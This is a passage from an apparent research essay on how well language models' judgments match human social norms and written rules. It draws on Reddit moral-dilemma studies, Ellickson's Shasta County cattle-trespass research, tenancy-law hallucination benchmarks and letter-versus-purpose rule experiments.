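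Leniency towards posters can by itself produce differences in agreement between topics. With the error rates that Li and colleagues report, the models' majority would agree with the forum on 85% of cases in a topic where the forum blames 20% of posters, and on 74% where it blames 60%. The forum could well blame few posters in neighbour disputes, because the poster is often the person disturbed by the noise. Models would then look well aligned on neighbours because they tend to side with the poster and the forum usually does too.

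All this comes from an English-language forum, and the models' verdicts also depend on language. When Li and colleagues translated the posts into Chinese, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 excused many posters whom they had blamed in English. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), which also uses 847 of the forum's dilemmas, tests the language of the dilemma separately from the language in which the model reasons. Changing the dilemma's language shifted verdicts by 3.5 percentage points, and changing the reasoning language shifted them by 7.2. The size of these errors in Danish is therefore hard to guess from the English results.

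### Do people agree more about neighbours?

Consensus can explain the Danish pattern only if models agree with people more where people agree with one another, and if Danes agree with one another more on the five high-scoring topics than on the rest. The Reddit results support the first condition, but nobody has shown the second.

The same Reddit forum would be a good place to look for differences of this kind. Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*, used a topic model to sort 102,998 of its posts into 70 clusters, then named and merged these by hand into 47 topics and a remainder. Several topics resemble the Danish ones. The table gives the number of posts in some of them, summed from the cluster sizes in the paper's supplement.

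| Topic | Posts | Some typical words | Nearest Danish topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roommates | 2,263 | rent, lease, apartment | Shared living |
| Housework | 1,466 | dish, laundry, chore | Shared living |
| Living | 1,335 | door, neighbor, guest, rule | Neighbours, shared living |
| Smoking | 796 | neighbor, yard, fence, tree | Neighbours |
| Sleep | 1,678 | bed, wake, couch | Sleep |
| Food | 2,266 | cook, dinner, vegan | Plant-based diets |
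| Money | 6,488 | pay, save, ticket | None |
| Relationships | 8,536 | date, boyfriend, visit | None |

The topics mix codified and tacit norms. "Smoking" includes quarrels over fences and trees, where some law often applies, and "roommates" covers both leases and dirty pans.

Nguyen and colleagues chart the proportion of posts in each topic in which the forum blames the poster. They note that the forum mostly clears posters who write about family. These proportions help estimate the effect of leniency, but they do not measure consensus, because a topic where the forum blames half of the posters could consist entirely of unanimous verdicts.

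Measuring consensus requires counting the comments on each post. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* for 135 dilemmas from 32 of the 47 topics, with at least 50 verdicts each. They define controversy as the minority's share of the verdicts, or 1 − c in the notation above. They deliberately picked many divisive posts, so their sample can't be used to estimate how divided people usually are on each topic. But they drew it from Nguyen and colleagues' public data, which include more than seven million comments with verdicts. Anyone could use those data to average the majority's share separately for all posts about roommates and all posts about relationships.

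If neighbour disputes turned out to be more one-sided, consensus would fit the Danish results at least as well as codification does. It could also explain the sleep and diet topics, which codification does not.

### Can a written rule create consensus?

The two explanations may overlap, because writing a norm down can create consensus. Suppose the residents of a building disagree about whether 11 p.m. is too late for drumming, until a residents' meeting sets quiet hours from 10 p.m. Afterwards most of them might say that 11 is too late, because that is now the rule. The written rule would then have raised the model's agreement with the residents by changing the residents' opinions.

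Chen and colleagues tested whether people change their minds when they learn what others think, which is one step in this process. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas and stated their confidence. Some then saw what percentage of forum users agreed with them, while a control group labelled the dilemma's topic. Everyone then judged the dilemma again. Participants who saw the percentages changed their verdict or lost confidence in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% in the control group. Where participants had room to become more confident, they did so in 25.9% of cases after seeing the percentages, compared with 8.6% in the control group. They wavered more when more forum users disagreed with them.

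A house rule similarly lets residents know that most people at the meeting wanted quiet by 10. It also comes with a sanction, which might make it more persuasive or just make people resent it. But the participants saw percentages, not rules, so the experiment makes the process plausible without showing that it happens.

The experiment also casts some doubt on the forum as a measure of consensus. Commenters can read earlier comments, so they may appear to agree more than they would if asked separately. In that case, the true noise ceiling is lower than the one estimated from the comments.

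Consensus could lead to codification rather than the reverse, because a rule that everybody wants is easy to pass. Or people may write rules mainly where custom has failed to settle the matter, as Lejerbo's template for house rules suggests. Codified norms could therefore have either more consensus than tacit ones or less, perhaps depending on the topic.

### Matching cases on consensus

A fairer test would compare codified and tacit norms that people agree on equally. For example, researchers could pair a tenant who plays the drums at 2 a.m. with a customer who jumps the queue at a bakery, if 95% of people condemn each. They could also pair more divisive cases, such as a tenant who keeps a cat despite a ban in the lease and a guest who brings a cat along unasked, if 60% condemn each. If consensus alone explains the gap between codified and tacit norms, models should do equally well on both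 cases in a pair. If codification helps models directly, they should do better on the codified case.

The pairs would also need to match in whether the majority blames the narrator, since a lenient model does worse on stories where the majority does. Coders would have to know which building's rules apply to each story, and forum posts may not include that information.

For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 30,000 situations from the forum's post titles, along with many from other sources, and had annotators label norms about them. The labels include how many people the annotator expects to agree with a norm and whether the action is legal. A tempting shortcut would be to match cases on expected agreement and compare them by legality.

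People seem to be poor at guessing how many others agree. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) examines 400 of these norms, each with guesses from 50 people. Krippendorff's alpha among the annotators was −0.032, so they agreed no better than chance. (Alpha can be this low even when most people choose the same option, because high agreement is then expected by chance.) Eleven language models agreed with one another slightly more, with alphas of 0.109 to 0.155 depending on the prompt. Most other norms in the collection have a label from only one person. Legality is also a poor stand-in for codification, since a building's house rules can forbid having a friend to stay for two weeks even though it is legal.

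Counting actual verdicts would be better, and the forum is large enough for it. Researchers would need about 900 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 85% agreement. The roommates and living topics together contain about 3,600 posts, whereas the Moral Dilemma Dataset has only 1,618 dilemmas across all topics. Posts with many comments would make the best pairs. With 32 verdicts, the standard error of an 80% majority is about seven percentage points, so two posts that look equally one-sided may differ in their actual level of consensus.

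Even perfectly matching written and unwritten norms on consensus would answer only part of the question, because it would exclude any effect that writing a norm down has through consensus. Written rules could make people's judgments much easier for a model to match by increasing agreement among them, and the matched comparison would still find no effect. To measure that effect, researchers would have to survey a building's residents before and after a meeting adopts a written rule, and preferably also survey residents of a similar building that adopts none.

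Matching written and tacit norms on human agreement could also hide a real effect. If 95% of people agree on a tacit norm, something other than a written rule explains the agreement. Perhaps parents teach the norm to every child, or the case is obvious. Either could also make the norm easier for models, and so cancel out the advantage that a written rule gives them on the other norm in the pair.

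## Whether neighbours, tenants and traders follow written rules

Learning a written rule does little to help a model track social norms, and may even hurt, if people do not judge one another by that rule. In *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986), Ellickson found that neighbours in rural Shasta County, California, settled disputes over stray cattle by custom and mostly ignored the law. His study is a good test of whether people follow written rules, because the law differed between parts of the county while the problem stayed the same.

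### Open range and closed range

Most of Shasta County is open range. If cattle wander onto a neighbour's unfenced land and eat his hay, their owner generally owes him nothing, even if the owner was careless. In closed range, the owner must pay for the damage however careful he was. The county's elected board of supervisors can close the range area by area, and a 1981 map showed 28 areas closed since 1945. In 1973 the board closed 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain, where loose cattle had been raiding an alfalfa field and drifting onto the highway. Ranchers named the area "Caton's Folly" after a supervisor who had voted for the change.

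Even in open range, an owner is liable if he deliberately drives his cattle onto someone else's land, if they break through a "lawful fence" around it, or if the animals are goats or pigs instead of cattle. A lawful wire fence has three tightly stretched strands of barbed wire on posts at most 16½ feet apart.

Ellickson chose the county to test an argument that the economist Ronald Coase made in 1960 using the example of a farmer and a rancher. Suppose stray cattle would destroy $100 of crops a year and a fence would cost $60 a year. If the rancher is liable, he builds the fence because it is cheaper than paying for the crops. If he is not liable, the farmer can offer him $80 to build it, and both gain $20. If the fence cost $150, nobody would build it under either rule. So as long as bargaining costs nothing, the law determines who pays but not whether there is a fence.

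Coase knew that real bargaining takes time and money. In Shasta County the law indeed made no difference to the fences between ranches and farms, but this was because neighbours started from custom, not because they had bargained around the law. For such small losses, learning and enforcing the law was not worth the trouble.

Ellickson based this on interviews with 28 landowners and 50 specialists, such as judges, insurance adjusters and county officials. Five people belonged to both groups. He checked what they told him against court files and aerial photographs. The landowners were probably older, wealthier and more active in local affairs than average, and cooperative people were more likely to talk to him, so the county may be somewhat less neighbourly than he describes.

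### What residents and lawyers knew

Ellickson asked 25 landowners whether they lived in open or closed range, and 21 answered correctly. He considers this unusually high, because there had been a furious dispute over closing the range at nearby Oak Run only six months earlier. He asked 11 landowners whether they had known when they bought their land, and only three had.

They believed that the cattle owner always pays in closed range and never pays in open range. This is roughly right for closed range but leaves out every exception in open range. Even the two most sophisticated open-range ranchers in the study did not know that a lawful fence would strengthen a farmer's claim.

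Lawyers, judges and insurance adjusters did worse in some ways. They wrongly assumed that a cattle owner in closed range had to pay only if he had been negligent, as in most American accident law. They also knew almost nothing about where the closed areas were. One lawyer who lived in the countryside and kept livestock was wrong about his own land, and one adjuster thought the whole county was closed. The best-informed people were the animal control officer and the brand inspector, who had no legal training, but even they did not know that driving cattle onto a neighbour's land is unlawful in open range.

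A language model that had learned California's agricultural code and the court decisions would probably know this law better than anyone in the county, but it would have learned very little about how the residents judged one another.

The residents did respond to the law on one point, at least as they understood it. They believed that closing the range made cattle owners much more liable when a car hit a cow on the road. Ellickson notes that they exaggerated this effect, but the belief made some ranchers reluctant to let their herds roam in closed range, and officials could put pressure on a careless owner by warning him that the board might close his area. A model that had learned the ranchers' version of the law would predict their behaviour here better than one that had learned the actual law.

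### The owner answers for his animals

In both kinds of range, nearly everyone held that an owner is responsible for what his animals do. One rancher explained his objection to free grazing by saying, "Suppose I sat down [uninvited] to a dinner your wife had cooked." A lawyer who also ranched said that a cattleman had a moral duty to fence in his animals to protect a neighbour's crops, even in open range, where the law put the burden on the neighbour. Another rancher, whose cattle had got through a broken fence and destroyed a neighbour's corn, insisted on paying for it because he "felt responsible". He said he would have felt the same under either rule.

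A second norm, that neighbours should put up with minor damage, softens the first. One farmer called this attitude "live and let live". Someone who finds a strange cow in his field phones the owner, who regards the call as a favour because the animal is valuable. The owner apologises, thanks the caller and fetches it. If the cow is hard to separate from the caller's herd, the two may agree to leave it there for weeks or months. The caller may spend $10 to $100 on feed, but the larger ranchers said they had never charged or been charged for this. Deer and elk also eat a good deal of everyone's grass, so people are used to small losses.

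This restraint works well if neighbours do each other about the same amount of harm. Suppose each of two ranchers suffers $50 of damage a year from the other's cattle, and pursuing a claim costs $30. If both claim, the payments cancel out and each has wasted $30.

When one side does most of the damage, neighbours keep rough mental accounts that cover much more than cattle. They share water, mend fences, burn brush together and staff the volunteer fire department, so a debt over cattle can cancel a debt over water. Ellickson tells of a man who lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to the cattle of a big rancher whom he calls Frank Ellis. Ellis offered him hay from his own barn. The man, who did not know he had a strong legal claim, declined, partly because he thought he should not have stacked the hay on unfenced land and partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt.

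Paying cash for damage can seem unfriendly. If a goat eats a neighbour's tomatoes, its owner should help replant them instead of paying. One man who had lost his corn accepted money only after some persuasion.

The residents gave Ellickson many examples of neighbourly conduct but never a general formula for it. The norm was at least partly implicit, like the norm for how far apart to stand in conversation.

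### From gossip to lawsuits

Residents punished owners who ignored these norms in stages. They began with gossip, which worked on ranching families who had lived there for generations and meant to stay. If that failed, they might drive the cattle somewhere that was very inconvenient for the owner to reach, and then threaten to kill them. Six landowners volunteered that they had made such threats, and Ellickson learned of two people who had shot stray cattle, which is a crime in California. One rancher said he had castrated a neighbour's troublesome bull after a law enforcement official promised to ignore it.

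Newcomers with small plots, or "ranchettes", were more inclined to call the county. Claims for money were rare, and lawsuits were rarer. In most years nobody in the county sued over damage by stray livestock. An adjuster at the company that insured most of the ranchers could not remember any such claim by a rancher in twenty years.

Residents saw this restraint as a virtue. One former supervisor said, "Being good neighbors means no lawsuits." About half of such remarks came from people with land in closed range, who had the most to gain from going to court.

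Ellis was in one of the two disputes in the area that reached lawyers. A ranchette owner kept three of Ellis's cattle for three months after they broke through a fence, then sued him for $750. Ellis countersued, alleging among other things that the man had shot two of his cows, and asked for $10,000 in punitive damages alone. They settled for $300 plus $100 in legal fees, which Ellis's insurer paid. Other residents called the people in both disputes "bad apples" and "odd ducks". The thousands of polite phone calls presumably left nothing that a model could learn from, unlike this dispute, which left a court file.

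The table compares the law with the custom.

| | Law in closed range | Law in open range | Custom in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss if a cow strays onto unfenced land? | The cow's owner | The landowner | The cow's owner, though neighbours overlook small losses |
| What can the landowner do at once? | Drive the cow off, or keep it and bill the owner | Drive the cow off | Phone the owner and help to fetch it |
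| What if it keeps happening? | Sue | Build a lawful fence, then sue if cattle break through | Gossip, then threaten the animal |
| May the landowner shoot the cow? | No | No | Some say yes, after a warning |

In closed range, the law and the custom hold the same person responsible but differ over how the other party should respond. Knowing the law would therefore help a model if a researcher asked only who was to blame, but might mislead it if the researcher asked for advice.

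### Norms in close-knit groups

In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, Ellickson (1989) proposed that members of a close-knit group tend to develop norms for everyday problems that maximise their total wealth. A group is close-knit if its members have continuing relationships that give each of them enough power and information to keep the others in line informally. Norms maximise wealth if they minimise the cost of reaching and enforcing agreements plus the gains people miss by failing to cooperate.

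In *Order Without Law* (1991), Ellickson put the hypothesis in terms of welfare and listed its conditions. Power must be widely shared within the group, information must circulate easily, and some basic rules, legal or otherwise, must already secure people's rights. Posner (1996), in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms*, restates the hypothesis and adds that members must have similar resources and that their cooperation must not harm outsiders.

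Ellickson's other main example is how whalers between about 1750 and 1870 decided who owned a whale that one ship had harpooned and lost and another had brought in. British whalers off Greenland hunted slow, docile right whales, and a boat owned a whale as long as the two were attached, usually by a line. American whalers often hunted sperm whales, which dive deep and fight hard, so lines broke or crews had to cut them. The Americans tended to give the whale to whoever had harpooned it first, as long as that crew kept up the chase. This rule caused more arguments, for instance about whether a chase was still on, but it rewarded the hardest part of the hunt. Ellickson admits that such explanations after the fact can be too neat. He claims only that the theory rules out some norms, such as letting a ship pull a dead whale off another ship's line.

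Deal (2011), in *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms*, argues that legal scholars relied on a court that had misunderstood whaling practice in the North Pacific, and so wrongly concluded that the fleet there had a single standard of ownership. According to Deal, whalers in the Sea of Okhotsk settled each dispute on its own merits. Ellickson had doubted that the first-harpoon rule was as universal as the parties in the court case had agreed it was. If Deal is right, a model that learned about whaling customs from law books would learn a rule that those whalers did not have.

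### Objections to Ellickson's account

In *The Irrelevance of Law*, published in *Reason*, the economist David Friedman objects that *Order Without Law* does not explain where efficient norms come from. He suggests that small groups with useful norms prosper, and that others join or imitate them. If so, norms that help only when everyone follows them should not arise. The whalers fit this pattern, since they had norms about who owned a whale but none to limit the catch, and they hunted one species after another almost to extinction.

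*Among the Tribes of Shasta County* (1993), a review essay, questions whether such norms arise because they save costs. Friends often split a restaurant bill equally even when it would be easy to work out what each person ate. Neighbours are reluctant to pay one another wages for mending a fence, although most ranchers have presumably hired labourers and know the going rate. Perhaps they think that neighbours do not pay each other. The essay also warns of a circular argument: if two neighbours' accounts do not balance, one can always assume that they will balance later.

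In *Beastly Neighbors*, the anthropologist Barbara Yngvesson doubts that the county was close-knit at all. Ranchers had old ties to county officials, and newcomers did not. The two groups used petitions and occasional lawsuits to fight over whose way of life would prevail. She points out that courts often treat quarrels between neighbours as a nuisance, and that a suit over a little hay would hardly repay its costs. So people may have put up with their losses because they had little choice, and not only because they were good neighbours.

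This could explain why there were so few lawsuits, but not why ranchers in open range felt responsible for damage that the law allowed them to ignore. It does weaken the idea that everybody shared one custom. Newcomers phoned officials about stray cattle more readily than ranchers did, and some of the ranchers who let their herds roam thought that anyone who disliked it should build a fence. How well a model's answers matched those of "people in Shasta County" would depend on which residents a researcher asked.

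Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, thinks the idea of law in Ellickson's *Order without Law* is too narrow. Ranchers and newcomers may ignore trespass law, but they own or lease their land under property law, which determines who counts as a rancher or a neighbour. Similarly, flatmates may never read their lease, but it determines who holds the tenancy and who has to leave if they fall out. People's answers and models' answers both presuppose such rules, so the rules will seldom show up as a difference in agreement.

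### Contracts while business lasts and when it ends

Unlike most neighbours, businesses usually have a written contract to fall back on. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers in Wisconsin about how manufacturers deal with disputes over contracts. Manufacturers too had a norm against going to court. A critic later objected that the study had no proper sample or statistics. Macaulay replied in *Stone Soup Mini-Course* that many researchers have found something similar in very different places.

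*Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein 2001) describes how the American cotton trade has rejected the state's rules in favour of its own written ones. Most merchants and mills make their contracts under rules drafted by private bodies and take disputes to the trade's own arbitrators. A model that applied the ordinary commercial code to such a dispute would be using the wrong text. For tenants, too, a building's house rules may be a better guide to what neighbours expect than a tenancy act.

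Merchants may also want different rules at different times. While they hope to keep trading, they may accept late deliveries, adjust prices and split losses. Once the relationship is over, they may prefer an arbitrator to apply the contract as written, because that flexibility was a favour to a partner and a former partner isn't entitled to it.

The whalers seem to have behaved similarly. No reported American court decisions from before the 1850s deal with who owned a whale at sea, and then several cases arose within about a decade. One explanation Ellickson offers is that the industry had begun to decline, so captains had less reason to protect relationships that might soon end.

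The same could happen in a tenancy. Suppose a landlady has for years accepted the rent a week late, and her tenant clears the snow from her steps. If he asks a model whether he may pay late again this month, the due date in the lease is a poor guide to what she expects. If he has given notice and they are arguing about the deposit, both may well start reading the lease. Knowing written rules should therefore help a model more with disputes between strangers, or between people who are parting, than with disputes between people who will keep dealing with each other.

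### When knowing the rule helps a model

Suppose every case has a yes-or-no verdict, and compare a model's verdicts with the local custom. Let s be the share of cases in which the written rule and the custom give the same verdict. Let q be the share in which the model matches the custom when it does not use the rule, and k the share of cases in which it applies the rule, regardless of whether the rule fits the custom. Its agreement with the custom is then

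A = ks + (1 − k)q = q + k(s − q).

Applying a written rule raises a model's agreement with custom if the rule matches custom more often than the model does without it, and lowers agreement if the rule matches less often. A rule must therefore match custom more closely to help a model that already understands the custom well. For example, suppose a model agrees with custom in 80% of cases without the rule, and applies the rule half of the time. Its agreement rises to 85% if rule and custom coincide in 90% of cases, and falls to 70% if they coincide in 60%.

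In Shasta County, law and custom agree on who is responsible for stray cattle in closed range but mostly disagree in open range. If half the cases came from each type of range, s would be about 50%. A model that held owners responsible for their animals in both would do much better than one that looked up the type of range.

Two housing cases show how this might work with individual people. The figures are invented.

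**The rule matches the custom.** A tenant in Ryhaven, the housing section in Aarhus, practises the drums at 7:30 on a Tuesday morning. The house rules require quiet until 8, and 90% of the residents think he should wait. A model that does not know the hours might assume most people are up by then, and so blame him only 40% of the time. It would agree with a randomly chosen resident 42% of the time (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1). A model that knew the rule and always applied it would agree 90% of the time.

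**The rule differs from the custom.** A student in Copenhagen has a friend to stay for ten days, though the building limits guests to one week. Nobody enforces the limit, and 80% of the residents see nothing wrong with the visit. A model that does not know the rule and accepts the visit 70% of the time would agree with a randomly chosen resident 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A model that applied the rule would always object, so it would agree only 20% of the time.

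A model does not have to apply every rule it knows. It could tell the student about the one-week limit and add that her neighbours are unlikely to mind. To do this reliably, it would need to know which rules people take seriously, and that is seldom clear from the text of a rule.

The quiet hours are less useful if the drummer's neighbour asks what to do about him. If her building is like Shasta County, most residents would want her to knock on his door first, and some would think less of her for writing to the landlord. A Danish housing estate may be rather different, because neighbours there share less than ranchers do, move more easily, and have a landlord whose job includes dealing with noise.

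Data from the Danish radio study could help settle this. Researchers could count how often the models advised a formal complaint in neighbour disputes, and how often the panel advised against one. Agreement on neighbour disputes was relatively high, so either the models did not often recommend complaints that the panel opposed, or they agreed with the panel on enough other points to offset those disagreements.

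## How well models know tenancy law and apply rules as people do

A model can weigh a written rule against local custom only if it knows the rule. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three chatbots know the law in different places by giving them the same everyday legal problems, each set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn.

The team took 100 problems from posts on Reddit's legal advice forum. A quarter were about housing, and the rest were about employment, family, and crime or traffic. They cut each post down to a sentence or two plus a question, and removed clues to where it came from. In one, a landlord has not returned a tenant's deposit after 45 days, and the question is how long the landlord can keep it.

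GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, had to answer the question, cite the exact provision behind the answer and summarise that provision. Two lawyers compared the summaries with the cited provisions. They recorded a minor hallucination if a summary was right in most but not all essential respects, and a major one if it was further off. For the deposit in Los Angeles, a model correctly gave the limit as 21 days but cited the wrong subsection, which counted as a minor hallucination.

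| Share of answers with a hallucination | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics, minor or major | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| All topics, major only | 24% | 37% | 46% |
| Housing, minor or major | 55% | 61% | 79% |
| Housing, major only | 29% | 41% | 61% |

Housing was the worst of the four topics, at 65% across the three cities. Employment was the best, at 44%.

Gemini's overall hallucination rate is low partly because it often answered that no written law applied, which the team did not count as a hallucination. It did this in 75 of its 300 answers. Among the answers that did cite a law, Gemini's rate rises from 53% to 71%, while the other two models' rates hardly change. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, particularly if they can search the web, but the differences between the cities are still interesting.

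### Codified everywhere, documented unequally

The models cited a statute, code, regulation or other codified instrument in 88.5% of all answers, and court decisions in only 1.4%. Some written rule therefore applied to nearly all the problems, in Sydney as much as in Los Angeles, so codification cannot explain why the models did worse in Sydney.

Curran and colleagues suspect that the models had seen less text about Sydney's law. Their best evidence comes from two Australian statutes that the models cited about equally often. The Fair Work Act applies to the whole country, and 39% of the answers that cited it contained a hallucination. The Residential Tenancies Act applies only in New South Wales, a state of about 8 million people. The models cited it 32 times and never got it right.

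The models did worse in London than in Los Angeles even though England has more people than California, so population can't be the whole explanation. The way a place organises its law may also matter. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, where a few large state codes cover most subjects, and 78 for London. The posts may also have been mostly American, since the team had to remove terms such as "DMV", and American problems may fit American statutes better.

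The models rarely invented a law (0.5% of answers). They usually named a real act but got the section or its content wrong. All three models named the same law for a problem about 40% of the time, but the same provision only 8% of the time.

This may matter less to a tenant than the rates suggest, because the lawyers graded only the citations and summaries, not the answers. A model can correctly tell a tenant that the landlord has kept the deposit too long but cite the wrong subsection, an error few people without legal training would notice.

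### Tests on tenancy statutes

In *Train, Retrieve, or Both?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tested citations to Ontario's Residential Tenancies Act and its main regulation. They collected 27 questions from tenant-law websites, like "How much notice must a landlord give to enter my unit?", and asked a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, for the right section and subsection. It got none right, and 81% of its citations were to provisions that do not exist.

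The team then trained the model on questions that another model had written from the statute. It learned the format of a citation, but its score rose only to 0.15, on a scale where the right section with the wrong subsection earns half a point. With a search tool that put relevant sections in the prompt, it scored between 0.33 and 0.48, depending on the set-up. Getting one more question right or wrong changes the score by almost 0.04, so only the large difference between the scores with and without search is reliable. Since the model was small even for 2026, the result mostly shows that training on a statute's content does not guarantee that a model can recall it by section.

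Larger chatbots also made mistakes about New York's rental law. In *Logical Lease Litigation*, Sehgal and Liu (2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini reached the wrong conclusion in three of ten cases. In one, a landlady wants to evict a disabled tenant from a rent-stabilised flat to live there herself. Both chatbots concluded that the eviction was allowed, although New York law protects the tenant. Sehgal and Liu's own system, which used a language model only to extract the facts and a hand-written program to apply the law, reached the right conclusion in all ten cases. A language model could therefore extract the facts well enough, which suggests that the chatbots' mistakes were about the law. But there were only ten cases, and Sehgal and Liu chose them and judged the answers themselves.

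*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger collection for the United States, with 6,853 yes-or-no questions about housing law in particular states and the statutes that answer them. The questions, which were made from a database of eviction laws, share few words with those statutes, so search tools that match words perform poorly. Tenants who describe a problem in their own words have the same difficulty finding the relevant law.

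The collection repeats each question for many jurisdictions, such as whether a company that owns a building needs a lawyer to represent it. According to *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), the answer varies between jurisdictions for 183 of the 226 questions. The other 43 have the same answer everywhere, so a model that knows the general pattern of American housing law will get them right in every jurisdiction.

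A model with only a general idea of the law can score well even on questions whose answer varies by jurisdiction. If the answer is yes in 36 of 48 jurisdictions, a model scores 75% by always answering yes. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* therefore compares jurisdictions on the same question, measuring how often the model gives "yes" a higher probability where the correct answer is yes than where it is no. A model that ignores the jurisdiction scores 50% on this measure, the same as guessing.

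The same questions could help separate knowledge of law from knowledge of norms. Researchers could ask tenants in two states with opposite laws what a landlord ought to do. If the tenants gave the same answer in both states but the models' answers changed with the law, the models would be tracking the law rather than the norm.

### Rules that only one organisation uses

House rules and bylaws are harder to test than statutes because many are local and some circulate only among residents. A model is unlikely to have learned a rule that was never in its training data, so it is often more practical to test whether the model can apply the rule when given the text.

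The admission rules of legal aid offices resemble house rules because each office writes its own and changes them often. Steenhuis and Westermann (2024), in *Getting in the Door*, gave eight models the rules of three offices in Missouri and 16 descriptions of tenants' problems. For each tenant and each office, the model had to accept the case, reject it or ask a question. The models' F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's verdicts that were correct with the share of the correct verdicts it found, ranged from 0.56 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4-turbo did best, perhaps because the team had used it to refine the instructions.

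GPT-4-turbo's score seems to have depended on how an office wrote its rules. It scored 0.94 with the longest and most detailed rules and 0.69 with those of an office that listed twelve separate grounds for taking a case. Two of its apparent errors were actually correct, because the researchers had overlooked that in Kansas City a tenant at risk of eviction qualifies even before the case reaches court.

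An experienced lawyer who read longer conversations with the system noticed a different kind of gap. For example, the model did not always recognise how serious a flimsy door or lock was, which people who have worked with tenants know but would not find in an office's rules.

Early versions of the system also suggested that tenants work things out with their landlords. Steenhuis and Westermann considered this inappropriate because the model's job was to apply the admission rules, so they changed the instructions to prevent it. But many ranchers in Shasta County would have given the same advice. So a model may well give informal advice by default and apply written rules only when told to.

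### The letter and the purpose of a rule

People who know and accept a rule can still disagree about what it forbids. Suppose the residents of a flat ban shoes indoors to keep the floor clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand-new shoes violates the rule's text but not its purpose, and someone who walks in with filthy bare feet does the opposite.

| | The floor gets dirty | The floor stays clean |
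|---|---|---|
| **Visitor wears shoes** | Dirty boots: violates letter and purpose | Brand-new shoes: violates the letter only |
| **Visitor is barefoot** | Very dirty feet: violates the purpose only | Clean feet: violates neither |

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) compared how people and models judge such cases. The study used four rules: no shoes indoors, no dogs in a restaurant, no vehicles in a park and no shooting wild animals. Each rule came with four cases, one for each cell of the table. For example, a blind man's guide dog in the restaurant violates only the letter of the rule, while a badly behaved pet monkey violates only its purpose. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the person had broken the rule.

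The models might have memorised these cases, because Flanagan had already published them with other colleagues. The team therefore wrote a second set, in which a squawking parrot replaced the monkey, and tested four models whose training had ended before the new cases existed. They collected ratings from 115 people and ran each model 240 times.

A rule's letter and its purpose both affected the ratings of people and of every model. On the published cases, a violation of the letter raised people's ratings by about 3.1 points and the models' by 3.1 to 4.2. On the new cases, the effect fell to 2.8 points for people and 2.6 to 3.5 for the models. The researchers had expected the same results from both sets and could not identify how the sets differed, but the effect changed in the same direction for the models as for people. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the models' similarity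 to people.

In a second experiment with four newer models, Nunes and colleagues varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale. The median correlation between a model's average ratings of the cases and people's was about 0.91, and the lowest was 0.775, for GPT-5 Mini.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because half of the cases are easy. Suppose people gave dirty boots, new shoes, dirty feet and clean feet average ratings of 7, 5, 3 and 1. A model that based its ratings only on the rule's text would give 7, 7, 1 and 1, which would still correlate at 0.89 with people's ratings. The separate effect of purpose is better evidence that models don't just read rules literally. In the first experiment, violating a rule's purpose raised the models' ratings by 1.7 to 3.2 points.

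The vignettes are also easier than real cases because they state both the rule and the reason for it, while house rules often omit the reason. Ryhaven's rules, for example, allow a visitor with a pet to stay for seven days. If a friend brings a goldfish and stays for ten, whether she has violated the rule's purpose depends on what the residents were worried about when they adopted it.

People can also think that someone broke a rule without thinking she did anything wrong. Many hosts would agree that the guest in new shoes broke their rule and not mind. A model could therefore match people perfectly on what counts as a violation and still be stricter than they are about what should happen next.

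### Where models and people part

People's ratings of these cases varied more than ratings from repeated runs of the same model. In the first experiment, the typical spread of ratings for a case (the standard deviation) was 1.16 points among people and 0.57 to 0.70 points for the models, even though Nunes and colleagues had chosen settings to bring the spreads as close together as possible. Models judging Reddit dilemmas similarly tended not to give the minority's verdict.

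People also give more weight to a rule's purpose, and less to its wording, when they have to answer quickly. In the earlier human experiment, some participants had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds first. Violating a rule's wording increased the share of participants who said the person had broken the rule, by 48 percentage points in the hurried group and 66 in the group that waited. Violating its purpose increased that share by 39 points in the hurried group and 24 in the other. A neighbour who answers the door at midnight may therefore give more weight to a rule's purpose than they would at a residents' meeting a week later.

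When told to hurry, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 ignored the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed their answers as people do, and several other models changed theirs in ways that people don't. Nunes and colleagues argue that a model which ignores a time limit that does not affect it may understand rules perfectly well, even though its answers are less human. Such a model would still lose points in a test of agreement with people.

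The team also varied how long models reasoned before answering, this time with five models from 2026 or shortly before. Reasoning length made no clear difference for most of them. Claude Sonnet 5 gave slightly less weight to the text when it reasoned more, whereas people give the text more weight after waiting.

### Models and judges

Other experiments have compared models with judges in cases where following the law can leave someone worse off. For *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car that her friend is driving, and a court puts her damages for pain and similar harm at $750,000. She gets the full amount under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law, which capped such damages at the time. The judge only has to decide which state's law to use.

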